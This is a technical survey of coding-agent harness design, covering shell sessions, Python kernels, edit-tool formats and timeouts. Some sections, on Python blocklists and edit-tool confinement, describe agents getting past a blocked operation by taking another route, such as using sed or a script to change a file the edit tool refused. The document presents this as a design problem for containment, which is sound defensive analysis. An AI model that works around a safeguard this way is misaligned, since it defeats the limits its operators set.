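Claude Code has switched from one lasting session to separate commands. *BashTool*, a third party's copy of an early Claude Code prompt, describes a persistent shell session. In the current documentation, Anthropic states that each command runs in a separate process and that environment variables don't persist. The working directory does carry over if the command ran in the foreground, succeeded, and ended inside the project or another folder the user has approved. If the command ended elsewhere, Claude Code returns to the project folder and notifies the model. Subagents, which Claude Code starts to handle part of a task, never carry over a change of directory. Servers and other long-running programs run as background tasks.

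Anthropic therefore recommends a lasting session to developers who build their own harness, but its own product, Claude Code, runs each command in a separate process. The difference is smaller than it seems because Claude Code restores the working directory, the most useful piece of state, between commands.

The coding agent Crush also replaced its shared shell with an independent one for each command, in a code change by the developer kujtimiihoxha titled *chore: auto background and remove persistent shell*. The model can now specify the working directory in its request. If a command takes longer than a minute, it moves to the background, and the model receives an ID it can use to read the output or stop the command.

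OpenAI's Codex can keep individual programs running between turns. *Unified execution (#3288)*, a change to its code, introduced an experimental tool that runs a program in a pseudo-terminal and assigns it a session ID. The model can use the ID to return to the program in a later turn, so it can use a debugger. By November 2026, RECEIPT classed the Codex submissions to Terminal-Bench as using pseudo-terminals, and those of Claude Code and Gemini CLI as using pipes. OpenHands also has an interactive terminal, demonstrated with an agent that opens a Python prompt, asks for the time and exits.

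Persistent shells are still in use. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) includes the prompt text for a bash tool that, according to its description, keeps its state between commands. The description also instructs the model to start long-running commands in the background. But Claude Code and Crush both began with one shared shell and later switched to separate commands. When those weren't enough, both added dedicated support for background programs.

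### What each choice means for safety

In a lasting session, a command's effect depends on the commands before it. Which `build` folder `rm -r build` deletes depends on the last `cd`, which may have run twenty turns earlier. An earlier command may also have redefined a familiar command name to run something else, or loaded a password into an environment variable that every later program inherits. A person who approves commands one at a time sees none of this unless the harness shows it. When each command runs in a separate process, the directory and settings are usually in the command itself or its recorded arguments, so a reviewer can judge it mostly on its own.

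Developers can log commands in both designs. Anthropic advises them to record each command before it runs and its output afterwards, so that even a command that hangs leaves a trace. A lasting session's log is harder to interpret because an investigator has to replay earlier commands to reconstruct the effect of a later one. Once an interactive program such as a Python prompt or a debugger is open, the agent's input goes to that program, and a log or rule that covers only shell commands will miss it.

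However, running commands in separate processes does not contain what they can do. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of 13 agents' source code, lists mini-SWE-agent's "stateless subshells" alongside Docker containers in a table of isolation strategies. A new process protects the next command from leftover variables, but it runs with the same user's rights as the last one and can delete the same files. Commands can also affect later ones through the disk, for instance by changing a script that the agent runs the next day.

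Running commands separately makes it easy to restrict each one differently. The harness starts every command, so it could block network access for a test run and allow it when installing a library. With one lasting shell, the simplest approach is to apply the same restrictions to the whole session, and Anthropic recommends doing this with a container or a virtual machine.

Background processes can outlive the command that started them in either design. RECEIPT tested this with a small program that recorded how long it ran. When a Claude Code subagent started the program through the harness's background mode, the program ended as soon as the subagent finished. When the subagent used the shell's own background operator instead, the program ran to completion. A forgotten process of this kind can occupy a network port or keep writing to files, and a harness that tracks only its own background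 tasks has no record of it.

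## Python interpreters and kernels that keep their state

Python presents the same choice as the shell. A harness can start a new Python process for each piece of code, or it can keep one process alive and send it code as the agent works. It can also let the model's code call the harness's own tools. The arrangements work as follows:

- **Script.** The model writes a program, Python runs it from top to bottom, and the process ends. Only the output and any files remain.
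- **Kernel.** The harness sends a piece of code, or cell, to a Python process that stays alive. Variables, functions and imports remain in memory for the next cell. The term comes from Jupyter, the notebook software that many data analysts use.
- **Tool calls written as code.** The model writes a program in which the harness's tools appear as functions. The program can call several tools and pass results between them in a single turn. It can run as a script or in a kernel.

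A Jupyter kernel sends a message when it finishes a cell, whereas with a shell session the harness has to infer when a command has finished.

### Loading a log once

Suppose an agent is investigating server errors on a web shop. It has a log with one row per request, giving the time, the page and a status code, where 500 or more means a server error. The log takes 40 seconds to load, and each question about it takes one second to answer. The agent has to find how many requests failed, which page failed most often, and when that page began to fail.

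| Question | Code sent to the kernel | Kernel | Separate scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many failures? | `import pandas as pd`<br>`log = pd.read_csv("requests.csv")`<br>`print((log.status >= 500).sum())` | 41 s | 41 s |
| Which page? | `bad = log[log.status >= 500]`<br>`print(bad.page.value_counts().head(1))` | 1 s | 41 s |
| Since when? | `print(bad[bad.page == "/checkout"].time.min())` | 1 s | 41 s |
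| Total | | 43 s | 123 s |

If loading takes L seconds and each of n questions takes q seconds, the kernel takes L + nq seconds and the scripts take n(L + q), so the kernel saves (n − 1)L seconds. It saves few tokens, because both versions print only the answers and the scripts add only the repeated loading code.

The agent couldn't ask all three questions as written in a single script, because it needs the second answer ("/checkout") to write the third. But the first script could save the failed requests to a small file, and later scripts could load it quickly. This gives most of the benefit of a kernel, and the file survives if Python crashes.

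### When old state hides a mistake

Because a kernel keeps its state between runs, a leftover variable or module can make a fix appear to work until someone runs the program in a new process.

Suppose the agent is repairing the shop's price calculation. In the kernel it sets `RATE = 0.2`, defines `price(x)` as `x * (1 + RATE)`, and gets 120 for an item that costs 100. It copies the function into `shop.py` but forgets the line that sets `RATE`. Calling `price(100)` in the kernel still gives 120, because the kernel has the function and the variable in memory. A new process that calls the function from `shop.py` stops with an error.

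Imported modules cause a similar problem. Python reads a module's file the first time a process imports it, and later imports in that process reuse the result even if the file has changed. Suppose the agent corrects `shop.py`, imports it into the kernel and sees the right price, then misspells a name while tidying the file. If it imports the module again and repeats the test, it still sees the right price because the kernel is using the earlier version. If the kernel had instead imported the module before the fix, the agent would still see the wrong price after it and might go on changing code that is already correct.

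Python can reload a module on request, but code that has already imported a function from it by name keeps using the old version. For a more reliable check, the agent can use a new process, either by restarting the kernel and rerunning everything or by running the tests from the shell, which starts a separate Python process. SWE-bench grades each patch on a restored copy of the code, so leftover kernel state can't help an agent there.

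*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists "silent execution errors" among the ways actions written as code can fail. An outdated module fits this description because Python gives no error or warning. It is unclear how often coding agents run into this problem.

### The CodeAct proposal

There are reasons to give agents Python besides saving loading time. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed that agents request tools by writing Python code instead of using fixed formats, an approach they named CodeAct. Most agents at the time wrote each request as a line of text in a set layout or as JSON, a text format for structured data, such as `{"tool": "get_price", "item": "lamp"}`.

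Their main argument is that code can combine operations. An agent can look up 20 prices with one loop, while an agent limited to one JSON request per turn needs 20 turns. Code can also store a result in a variable, pass it to another tool, or act only if a condition holds. Models' training data contains far more code than JSON tool requests. Python also has thousands of existing packages, whose error messages help the model correct its mistakes.

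The researchers tested the argument about familiarity separately, using tasks from the API-Bank benchmark that need only one tool call, so loops and variables gave Python no advantage. Seventeen models wrote the call in Python, JSON and plain text, and the researchers checked whether running it gave the right output. Python was the best format for eight models, but the November 2023 version of GPT-4 got 82.7% right with JSON and 76.7% with Python. The researchers suspect that the makers of commercial models had trained them specifically on JSON. If so, familiarity is a weak reason to prefer Python, because developers can train a model on whatever format they choose.

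To test the argument about combining operations, the team wrote 82 tasks in areas such as travel planning, finance and web browsing. Most needed several calls to several tools. The model got no worked examples and had up to ten turns, and the run ended early if it submitted the right answer. The table gives success rates, with the average number of turns in brackets, for five of the seventeen models:

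| Model | Python | JSON | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 74.4% (5.5) | 52.4% (7.6) | 53.7% (7.7) |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 67.1% (6.6) | 56.1% (7.6) | 45.1% (8.0) |
| Claude 2 | 54.9% (7.2) | 39.0% (8.3) | 29.3% (8.5) |
| Claude Instant 1 | 20.7% (8.8) | 31.7% (8.6) | 24.4% (8.9) |
| Lemur 70B | 13.4% (9.1) | 15.9% (9.3) | 12.2% (9.4) |

The newer GPT-4 solved 61 tasks with Python and 44 with text. That gap is about 2.8 standard errors even if one treats the two sets of tasks as separate, so it is unlikely to be chance. Python also came first for 12 of the 17 models, counting two ties, one of which had every format at zero. Weak models gained little, probably because they could hardly do the tasks in any format.

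These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the tasks were designed to suit code and JSON agents are no longer limited to one request per turn. Barbaste and colleagues report, for instance, that Codex's prompt includes an instruction to make tool calls in parallel whenever possible. Parallel calls would help with the 20 prices, but one call can't use the result of another.

A more basic limitation for software engineering is that none of the tasks involved repairing a program, and Wang and colleagues compared Python only with JSON and text, not with bash. A shell also has loops and variables, and can send one program's output to another. The experiment is good evidence that a strong model benefits from being able to combine operations, but it doesn't show that an agent with a shell also needs Python.

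### How OpenHands joined a kernel to a shell

OpenHands originally gave its agent both a bash shell and a Jupyter kernel. CodeAct's first author, Xingyao Wang, also led this project, and its default agent is named CodeActAgent. *OpenHands* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a harness that started a Docker container for each task, with a small server program inside that maintained the shell, the kernel and a web browser. The model replied with a shell command, a Python cell or a browser action, and the server ran it and returned the output as an observation.

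The shell and the kernel shared the container's files but not memory. For instance, a variable exported in the shell didn't reach a kernel that was already running. The combination was still useful because the agent could explore data in the kernel and then run the tests in a fresh process from the shell.

OpenHands also loaded a library of helper functions into the kernel. Some were Python versions of the shell commands that SWE-agent had added for editing and scrolling through files. The developers added a function only if the model couldn't easily write the code itself, or if the job needed another model, such as one that describes images. They left out a function for reading CSV files, for example, because models can already do that with pandas.

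In November 2024 the developers moved to tool calling, the kind of format CodeAct had argued against. Neubig and Wang (2024), in *OpenHands CodeAct 2.1*, report that the new version solved 53% of SWE-bench Verified. They had also switched to a newer Claude model and made it easier for the agent to move between directories, so the score doesn't show how much the format contributed. The agent still worked by running Python and bash. A JSON request can carry a whole program as its argument, so a harness can use tool calling and keep most of what CodeAct offered.

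The developers later rebuilt the agent as a software development kit (SDK), a package for building agents into other programs. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the model sends tool calls as JSON and the harness checks the arguments against a declared format before running anything. The OpenHands quick-start example imports a terminal, a file editor and a task list, but no Python kernel. An agent that needs variables to persist between calls can open a Python prompt in the terminal.

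The SDK keeps all the harness's changing state in one record, including a log of every action and observation. The harness can save this record and resume from it after a crash. The record does not include the memory of a program running in the terminal, and it would not include a kernel's variables.

By default, the agent and its tools now run in one process on the user's own machine, and a developer can move the same agent into a container by changing a few lines of code. In the old design, which required a container, the agent or the container could crash while the other kept running, which corrupted the session. Wang and colleagues ran both versions side by side for 15 days. The old version had 78.0 system-caused errors per 1,000 conversations and the new one had 30.0, mainly because the new version no longer depends on network connections between its parts. With Claude Sonnet 4, both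 versions solved 68.0% of SWE-bench Verified.

The redesign therefore improved reliability without lowering this score, but it changed too many things at once to show the effect of any one of them. It also weakened the default protection, because an agent outside a container runs commands with the user's permissions.

### Tools called from code

CodeAct's central idea returned in 2025, now mainly as a way to save tokens. Many agents connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic launched in 2024. Most harnesses put the description of every connected tool into the prompt and pass every result through the model. If a user asks an agent to copy the transcript of a two-hour meeting from one service to another, the model has to read the transcript and then write it out again, which could add 50,000 tokens, according to Anthropic's *Code execution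 with MCP*.

The post proposes presenting each tool as a code file in a folder. The agent looks through the folder, reads only the files it needs, and writes a program that calls those tools. The transcript then goes directly from one service to the other. A program can also fetch a 10,000-row spreadsheet and print only five rows. The post's best-known figure, a reduction from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, comes from a worked example, not a benchmark.

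Anthropic has since built this into its developer platform, and its *Programmatic tool calling* explains how it works. Claude writes code that runs in a container on Anthropic's servers. When the code calls one of the developer's tools, it pauses while the developer's program runs the tool and returns the result to the code. Claude normally sees only what the code prints at the end. In one example, a script checks the expenses of 20 employees and returns only those who went over budget. Without the script, the check would take 20 turns and hundreds of kilobytes of data.

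The one measured result comes from Anthropic, which found that adding these calls to basic search tools improved performance by 11% on average and reduced input tokens by 24% on two web research benchmarks, BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA. This gain is useful but much smaller than the one in the worked example, and neither benchmark involves repairing software. The saving also depends on the code keeping the right information, because the model can't use information in rows that the code leaves out.

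The May 2025 version of Anthropic's hosted tool for running code ran only Python, and the August version added bash and file operations, according to Anthropic's documentation. The January 2026 version added tool calls from code and an interpreter that keeps its variables. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* states that this interpreter is available only with programmatic tool calling. Otherwise, Claude writes a Python file and runs it with a bash command.

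Codex can also run tool calls as code, using V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, has an experimental mode in which a single tool runs the model's scripts against all connected MCP tools. Barbaste and colleagues found both in the source code, but their study doesn't measure performance, so the savings are unknown.

Coding agents may gain less from writing tool calls as code than other agents do. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *Code execution with MCP* that he no longer uses MCP with coding agents, because command-line programs and code libraries do the same jobs. An agent with a shell can already search a log, sort the matches and print the first five in one command. Tool calls written as code are most useful for services that have no command-line program.

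### Why limits inside Python are weak

Blocking the functions that delete files, contact the network or start other programs is a weak way to make a Python tool safe. The check and the model's code share one process and its memory, so the code may be able to reach or change the check. The blocklist also has to cover every way to perform a blocked operation, which is difficult because any library can open files or start programs itself, and many libraries contain compiled code that a check written in Python doesn't inspect.

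An agent can get past a blocklist without hostile intent. When a function returns an error, a model will often try another way to finish the task, which the blocklist may not cover. A short list of permitted functions would be stricter but would exclude most of the packages that make Python useful.

Containment therefore has to come from outside the interpreter. A program needs the operating system to open a file or a network connection, so a restriction in the operating system applies whichever function the program uses. Anthropic's reference page for Ruby programmers indicates that its interpreter that keeps state uses gVisor, a sandbox that intercepts a program's requests before they reach the main operating system. The early OpenHands design put the Python kernel in a container for the same reason.

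Programmatic tool calling also needs this protection. The developer's program receives each call to its own tools and can refuse it, but calls to Python's ordinary functions run inside the container without passing through that program.

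## Commands for editing files

An agent with a shell or a Python interpreter can already change any file it has permission to write. Most harnesses still give the model a separate edit command, because models often make mistakes when they write changes as shell commands. There are six common ways to change a file:

- **Whole file.** The model writes out the complete new version.
- **Shell utility.** The model uses a program such as `sed`, which replaces text that fits a pattern.
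- **Line range.** The model gives the first and last line to replace, and the new text.
- **Exact string.** The model quotes the old text and gives the new text.
- **Patch.** The model lists the lines to remove and add, under a header that says where they belong.
- **Second model.** The model describes the change in words, and another model makes it.

### One change in four formats

Suppose a web shop's `shop.py` has 120 lines and charges every customer 20% tax. The agent has to make the rate depend on the country and round the amounts to whole cents. The function begins on line 40:

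```python
def total(cost, country):
    rate = 0.2
    tax = cost * rate
    return cost + tax
```

The last three lines have to become:

```python
    rate = RATES[country]
    tax = round(cost * rate, 2)
    return round(cost + tax, 2)
```

This is harder because another function, `quote(cost)`, contains the same three old lines. The agent has also just added a line at the top of the file to define `RATES`, so the lines to replace have moved from 41–43 to 42–44.

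| Format | What the model writes | A likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file | All 121 lines | It drops or alters a line it meant to copy |
| Line range | `edit 42:44` and the three new lines | It uses the old numbers, `41:43` |
| Exact string | The three old lines and the three new ones | The old lines match twice, or not at all |
| Patch | `@@ -42,3 +42,3 @@`, three removed lines and three added ones | The numbers in the header are wrong |

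With the old line numbers, the edit deletes the line `def total(cost, country):` and leaves the old `return` behind.

The exact string appears in both functions, so the tool can't determine which occurrence to replace. The model can fix this by including the `def` line in the old and new text. If it replaces every match instead, `quote` will use `country`, which isn't defined there. The match fails if the model writes `0.20` instead of `0.2` or gets the indentation wrong.

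The patch header specifies that three new lines replace the three lines starting at line 42. If the header specifies four new lines but only three follow, the patch is malformed, and the program that applies it will normally reject it.

A failed match or a malformed patch leaves the file unchanged and produces an error, which uses up one of the agent's turns. A wrong line number or a badly copied file can change the wrong code without producing an error. Rewriting the whole file also takes about 1,200 tokens, at ten tokens per line, compared with about 30 for the three new lines.

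`sed` can edit files, but the model has to specify line numbers or a pattern. Yang and colleagues found that multi-line edits with `sed` were cumbersome and could have side effects that were hard to notice. `sed` prints nothing when an edit succeeds, so the agent needs another command to see the result.

### SWE-agent's edit command

SWE-agent's original edit command replaces a range of lines. It relies on the file viewer, which shows the line numbers, and works as follows:

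1. The model writes `edit`, the first and last line numbers, the new text, and a marker for the end of the text.
2. The harness replaces those lines in the open file.
3. If it is a Python file, the harness runs flake8, a linter (a program that checks code without running it). It selects only eight error codes, which cover undefined names, duplicate arguments, bad indentation, invalid syntax and unreadable files.
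4. If the linter reports none of these errors, the harness keeps the edit and shows the model the new code around it.
5. If the linter reports any, the harness restores the old file. It shows the model the errors, the code as the edit would have left it, and the original code.

During development, the researchers tried leaving out parts of this error message and concluded that the error type, the rejected version and the original code were all useful. Without the error type, the model might misdiagnose its mistake. Without the rejected version, it repeated the same command more often. Without the original code, it had to look back several turns to find it, and sometimes based its next edit on an outdated or wrong version of the file.

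In the shop example, the linter would probably catch the edit that used the old line numbers, because the deleted `def` line defined `country`. It wouldn't catch an edit that replaced the wrong lines with valid code.

The check depends on the file being free of errors before the edit, which Yang and colleagues consider a fair assumption for the projects in SWE-bench. The procedure they describe rejects an edit if the linter reports anything, including an error that was already there. An agent therefore could not fix two syntax errors in the same file one at a time.

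The researchers also acknowledge that the check forces some edits into a fixed order. In one run, the agent removed an argument from the first line of a function in pvlib, a library for modelling solar power. The body of the function still used the argument, so the linter reported an undefined name and the harness reversed the edit. The agent would have had to remove the argument's uses first or change everything in one edit. The function was too long to fit in the viewer, so only the first option was practical. The same rule applies to the shop, where the agent has to define `RATES` before using it, and adding that definition shifts the line numbers.

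### What the edit command contributed

In the ablations by Yang and colleagues, SWE-agent's score on SWE-bench Lite fell from 18.0% to 15.0% without the linter, and to 10.3% without an edit command.

There is good evidence that the edit command helps. Without it, SWE-agent solved 23 fewer of the 300 tasks, a difference of 2.7 standard errors if the two sets of tasks are treated as separate, or 3.8 if the two systems' results were as similar as those of two reruns of one system. SWE-agent then did no better than the plain shell with a demonstration, which scored 11.0%, despite keeping its search commands and viewer. The evidence for the linter alone is much weaker, with a difference of nine tasks, or 1.0 to 1.5 standard errors.

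On the full benchmark, the linter rejected at least one edit in 1,185 of the 2,294 runs (51.7%). Among those runs, the median was three rejected edits and the maximum was 33. Rejected edits were less common in successful runs, but the paper's figures for them are inconsistent. The paper reports 113 of 286 runs as 31.5%, although 113 of 286 is 39.5%.

An attempt at editing had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but this fell to 57.2% after one failed edit. Difficult edits are more likely both to fail once and to keep failing, so the drop doesn't show that a failure made the agent worse at editing.

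The paper also defines recovery strictly, counting it as unsuccessful if the agent follows its failed edits with any action other than an edit, which would include rereading the file. By this definition, agents recovered 810 times and failed to 555 times. If the 57.2% is based on the same definition, it understates how often the agent eventually got the edit right.

### Line numbers or text

Later experiments suggest that models are better at quoting text than at giving line numbers. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to edit code in several formats. They tested it on five sets of short editing tasks:

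| Format | Average share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Patch with line numbers, changed lines only | 14.1% |
| Patch with line numbers and three unchanged lines on each side | 33.2% |
| The same, with line numbers also shown in the source code | 37.7% |
| Patch located by its text, with at least three unchanged lines | 54.4% |
| Complete new code | 57.1% |

The jump from 33.2% to 54.4% is the most informative result, because the two formats differ mainly in how they locate the change. But the researchers' own patch program used only the line numbers and ignored the surrounding text. Standard patch programs can search nearby for that text, so they might have applied some of the edits that failed. SWE-agent's edit command also gives the agent an easier task, since it only has to copy two line numbers from the viewer.

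Cheng and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap to patches that cut code into unnatural fragments. When the model rewrote complete functions instead, it scored 57.3%, about the same as when it rewrote all the code. They also trained the model to choose the shorter of this format and a full rewrite. This raised the score slightly, to 58.0%, and reduced cost and waiting time on long code by more than 30%.

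Locating a change by its text can also fail, because the text may appear more than once. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) tested formats on 97 edits whose correct result was already known, using software to produce the edits so that model errors could not affect the results. Exact-string edits failed in 11 cases, all because of repeated text. Patches with line numbers never failed, but they used 42% more tokens than the format the paper proposes, and in practice a model can get the line numbers wrong. For an agent, repeated text is the less serious problem because the tool can detect it and ask for more context.

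### Anthropic's edit tool

The agent Anthropic described in 2025 edits files by replacing exact strings. With an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it solved 49% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The model gives a file path, the old text and the new text, and the tool makes the change only if the old text appears exactly once in the file. Otherwise, the model gets an error message and can try again.

The tool also requires an absolute path, which begins at the top of the file system. A relative path depends on the current folder, and the model sometimes got relative paths wrong after leaving the project's main folder. For example, after the agent moves into the `tests` folder, `shop.py` might refer to a different file or to none, while `/work/shop/shop.py` still refers to the same file.

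Anthropic tried several ways of specifying edits and found string replacement the most reliable, but it published no figures for the comparison. The result agrees with the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, though they used a much smaller model and trained it for each format.

The popularity of exact-string editing is weaker evidence, because some agents probably copied it from others. *Inside the Scaffold* counts 5 of 13 agents with this kind of interface, including SWE-agent, which had adopted it by then, and treats the agreement as independent discovery. But some of the tools share the name `str_replace_editor` with Anthropic's, and Barbaste and colleagues found comments in other harnesses' editing code that credit competitors.

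The best format may also depend on the model. Aider, an open-source coding assistant, has 13 edit formats and selects one for each model. OpenCode gives GPT models a patch tool and other models an exact-string tool.

### How exact the match should be

Some harnesses accept old text that only approximately matches the file. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) tries nine kinds of match in turn and stops at the first that works. It starts with an exact match, then ignores spaces at the ends of lines. Later steps ignore indentation, or look for the first and last lines of the passage and accept a loose resemblance in between. Gemini CLI also loosens the match in stages, and calls a model to repair the edit if every stage fails.

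Loose matching saves turns when the model's only mistake is a space. But it is less safe than exact matching, because the tool may change a passage that only resembles the one the model meant. The shop's `total` and `quote` functions show how similar two passages can be. Pi, another coding agent, is more cautious and ignores only differences in spacing and in the form of characters such as quotation marks.

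Barbaste and colleagues argue that stronger models make strict matching more attractive. They cite Mistral Vibe, which switched to exact string matching between April and July 2026. However, they note that the earlier version never applied approximate matches, and only used them to suggest the closest text in error messages. The change was therefore smaller than a switch from loose to strict editing.

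Better instructions might also prevent failed matches. *AT-AT* (2026), a method that automatically improves tools using records of agents' runs, rewrote the description of OpenCode's edit tool. Under the new description, the model should reread the file after a failed match and copy the passage exactly, including spaces and line endings. It should also prefer one larger edit to many small ones in the same place.

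### Delegating the edit to a second model

When an edit command requires exact strings, the main model has to solve the problem and also reproduce old code character by character. Its context window is often full of code it read earlier and no longer needs. *SWE-Edit* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives the reading and editing to smaller models that each start with a clean context.

The Viewer receives a file and a question, such as where the program calculates tax. It returns line ranges, and the harness shows the main model only those lines. The Editor receives a file and an instruction in plain English. It writes exact-string replacements or, if the change is extensive, a new version of the whole file. The main agent never has to write an edit in a strict format.

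The researchers used GPT-5 as the main model and GPT-5-mini for the two helpers. They ran each setup three times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The baseline was a single agent with Anthropic's edit tool:

| Setup | Tasks solved | Cost per run of 500 tasks | Edits without format errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 69.9% | $243.70 | 93.4% |
| With Viewer | 70.3% | $225.00 | 94.3% |
| With Editor | 71.3% | $268.30 | 96.1% |
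| With both | 72.0% | $200.10 | 96.9% |

Using the Editor alone raised the cost by 10%, because the main agent looked at more code before giving its instructions. The Viewer made this extra reading cheaper, and using both helpers cut the cost by 17.9%. The gain of 2.1 percentage points is about ten tasks. Three runs per setup make this gain more credible than a single comparison would, but it is still small for a benchmark of this size, and the saving is the stronger result.

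With three other main models, the share of edits without format errors rose from 76–82% to 94–96%. This is partly a result of the setup, in which GPT-5-mini wrote the edits in every case. The share of tasks solved rose by 1.6 to 4.1 points, but with only 100 tasks per model, these gains could be due to chance. The measure of edit success also covers only format errors, so an edit that applies cleanly but is wrong still counts as a success.

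Zhang and colleagues also tried weaker editors. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 68.6% of edits were free of format errors, and the agent solved 68.5% of the tasks, 3.5 percentage points fewer than with GPT-5-mini. The main agent's own costs rose from $179.60 to $231.70. Failed edits now seem mainly to add expense, since a strong main model usually recovers from them. In 2024, by contrast, repeated failed edits accounted for almost a quarter of SWE-agent's unsuccessful runs on Lite.

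The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B to choose between replacing strings and rewriting the file. The share of edits without format errors rose to 81.1%, and the share of tasks solved rose to 69.9%, about the same as with GPT-5-nano. Most of this improvement came from the training rather than the choice of format, since a version trained to use only string replacement solved 69.4%. Replacing GPT-5-mini with the full GPT-5 as editor added 0.4 points and multiplied the editor's cost by 5.8.

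### What an edit tool can protect

An edit tool is also a convenient place for safety checks. The editor in *Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust* (2026) lets agents read the original C code but not change it. It also rejects paths outside the permitted folder and logs all the agents' changes consistently. The tool in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* requires a reason for each edit and can undo the last edit.

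The harness built by Fan and colleagues rejects edits to files that the agent hasn't read in the current session. It also stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, to detect whether something else has changed the file since.

A developer has to confirm in the code that an edit tool rejects edits to files the model hasn't read. In the description that OpenCode gives the model, its edit tool returns an error for such edits, but Barbaste and colleagues found no code in the tool that tracks which files the model has read.

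Even a real check covers only edits made through the tool. Suppose the shop agent's edit tool can write only inside `/work/shop`, but the agent also has an unrestricted shell. If the model tries to edit a settings file in the user's home folder, the tool returns an error. The model can then change the same file with `sed` or a short Python script, because the shell runs with the user's permissions. The change also bypasses the tool's linter, log and undo function. As with a blocklist in Python, this can happen without bad intent.

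Agents commonly have both a shell and an edit tool. SWE-agent and Anthropic's 2025 agent do, and Zhang and colleagues left the shell unchanged when they replaced the edit tool. Fan and colleagues point out that when they remove the file tools and leave only bash, the agent also loses the read-before-write checks, change tracking and automatic code checks that those tools provide.

An edit tool can confine an agent's writes if the agent has no other way to write. *Harness Handbook* (2026) describes such an agent, which applies changes that another model has planned. It can read, write and search within files but has no shell, so it can't run the project's tests itself.

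Allowing the agent to run only a test command wouldn't keep its writes inside the permitted folder. The agent could use the edit tool to put code in a test file in that folder, and running the tests would execute that code with all the permissions of the test process, including any permission to write elsewhere.

Gaps in recording are easier to fix than gaps in confinement, because a harness can monitor the files directly. According to *Inside the Scaffold*, the coding agent Cline records the project's state in a separate Git repository after every tool call. OpenCode takes similar snapshots at the start and end of each step. These records include changes made through the shell, and the user can restore an earlier version. They don't cover files outside the project or prevent changes. To prevent a change, the operating system has to apply the same restrictions to the edit tool, the shell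 and every program they start.

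## Limits on time and output

A command can run forever, and it can print more text than a model can read. Harnesses therefore stop waiting for a command after a timeout and truncate long outputs before the model sees them. Many also limit the cost or length of a whole run. These limits keep the agent working when something goes wrong, but they can also interrupt useful work or remove needed information.

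### Why commands hang

Some commands wait for input that never comes. Docker gives the example of `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights and may ask for a password. In Docker Agent, such a command hangs until the timeout, and the agent then usually gives up and prints instructions for the user to follow. Other commands, such as one that starts a web server, run until they are stopped. An agent's half-finished code may also contain an endless loop.

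From the outside, a test suite that computes silently for ten minutes looks the same as an endless loop. No general method can tell whether a program will finish, so harnesses rely on a clock. They have three main ways to deal with a command that might hang:

- **Close its input.** The harness does this when the command starts. The program then can't wait for an answer, but it may fail silently, as RECEIPT found.
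- **Stop it.** The harness kills the command and the other processes in its process group, as mini-SWE-agent does. A process can leave its group, so deleting the whole container is more thorough.
- **Move it to the background.** The command keeps running while the model continues with other work.

### How long different harnesses wait

Claude Code combines the last two methods, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*. So does OpenClaw, an open-source agent that isn't limited to coding, whose settings appear in OpenClaw's *Configuration*. The table shows the default limits of five harnesses:

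| Harness | Default limit | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Docker Agent | 30 seconds | The command times out |
| Claude Code | 2 minutes | The command usually moves to the background |
| Crush | 1 minute | The command moves to the background |
| Codex | 10 seconds | The model regains control while the program runs on |
| OpenClaw | 10 seconds, then 30 minutes | The command moves to the background, and the harness stops it at the second limit |

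In Docker Agent and Claude Code, the model can request a different time limit for a single command. Claude Code allows up to ten minutes unless the user changes the maximum. According to code quoted in *SWE agent DEEP DIVE*, SWE-agent reads its limit from a setting named `execution_timeout`, so the limit can differ between experiments. The evaluation software can also set a limit. The UK government's version of SWE-bench, a benchmark by Jimenez and colleagues, allows 210 seconds by default for each call to the shell, Python or the text editor.

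Claude Code makes three exceptions to its background rule. At the timeout, it stops any command that begins with `sleep`, any command that runs Git, and any compound command it can't fully parse. Anthropic doesn't explain the Git exception, but a Git command that kept running could change the project's files while the model was editing them.

An agent also needs to know when a background command ends. By default, OpenClaw notifies the agent when a background process exits, unless the process succeeded without printing anything. Claude Code has a tool that passes each new line of a command's output to the model as it appears. Both features could replace some of the calls that agents make only to check whether a process is still running.

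### Limits that are too short or too long

If the web shop's test suite takes three minutes and each tool call has a fixed limit of 30 seconds, the agent can't run the whole suite at once. It has to run the tests in small groups or submit untested code. GitHub's *Sandbox Configuration* recommends raising the limit for each tool call when full builds or slow test suites routinely exceed it. It also recommends compiling the project before the agent starts, so that the agent doesn't use up its own time waiting.

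Stopping a command doesn't undo what it has already done. Swif, a company that manages OpenClaw on employers' computers, warns that a very short limit can interrupt a package installation and leave partial changes behind. Similarly, if the harness stops a database update after 60 of 100 tables, running the update again may fail on the tables it has already changed.

With a long limit, a stuck command can hold up the agent and waste computing power. Moving the command to the background frees the agent, but the command keeps running. Under OpenClaw's defaults, an endless loop holds up the agent for ten seconds but can occupy a processor for half an hour. A long limit also gives an unintended command more time to do damage.

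Docker Agent has an optional feature that asks the user for the `sudo` password. The user has to answer before the command times out, so Docker recommends a longer time limit for commands that need the password.

### Telling the model what happened

The model needs to know when a command has been cut short. Suppose the harness stops the shop's tests after 30 seconds and returns only the output so far, which lists 40 passed tests and no failures. The model could reasonably conclude that the whole suite passed.

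Claude Code avoids this mistake by stating in the result that the command didn't finish within its time limit and is now in the background. The result also includes the task ID and the path of the output file. If the command included a change of directory, the result states that the change doesn't apply to later commands.

The same harness gives less information about memory. On Linux, users can cap the total memory that Claude Code's commands use. If the commands exceed the cap, the operating system kills one of them, and the result doesn't mention the cap. The model may then look for a bug in a program that merely ran out of memory.

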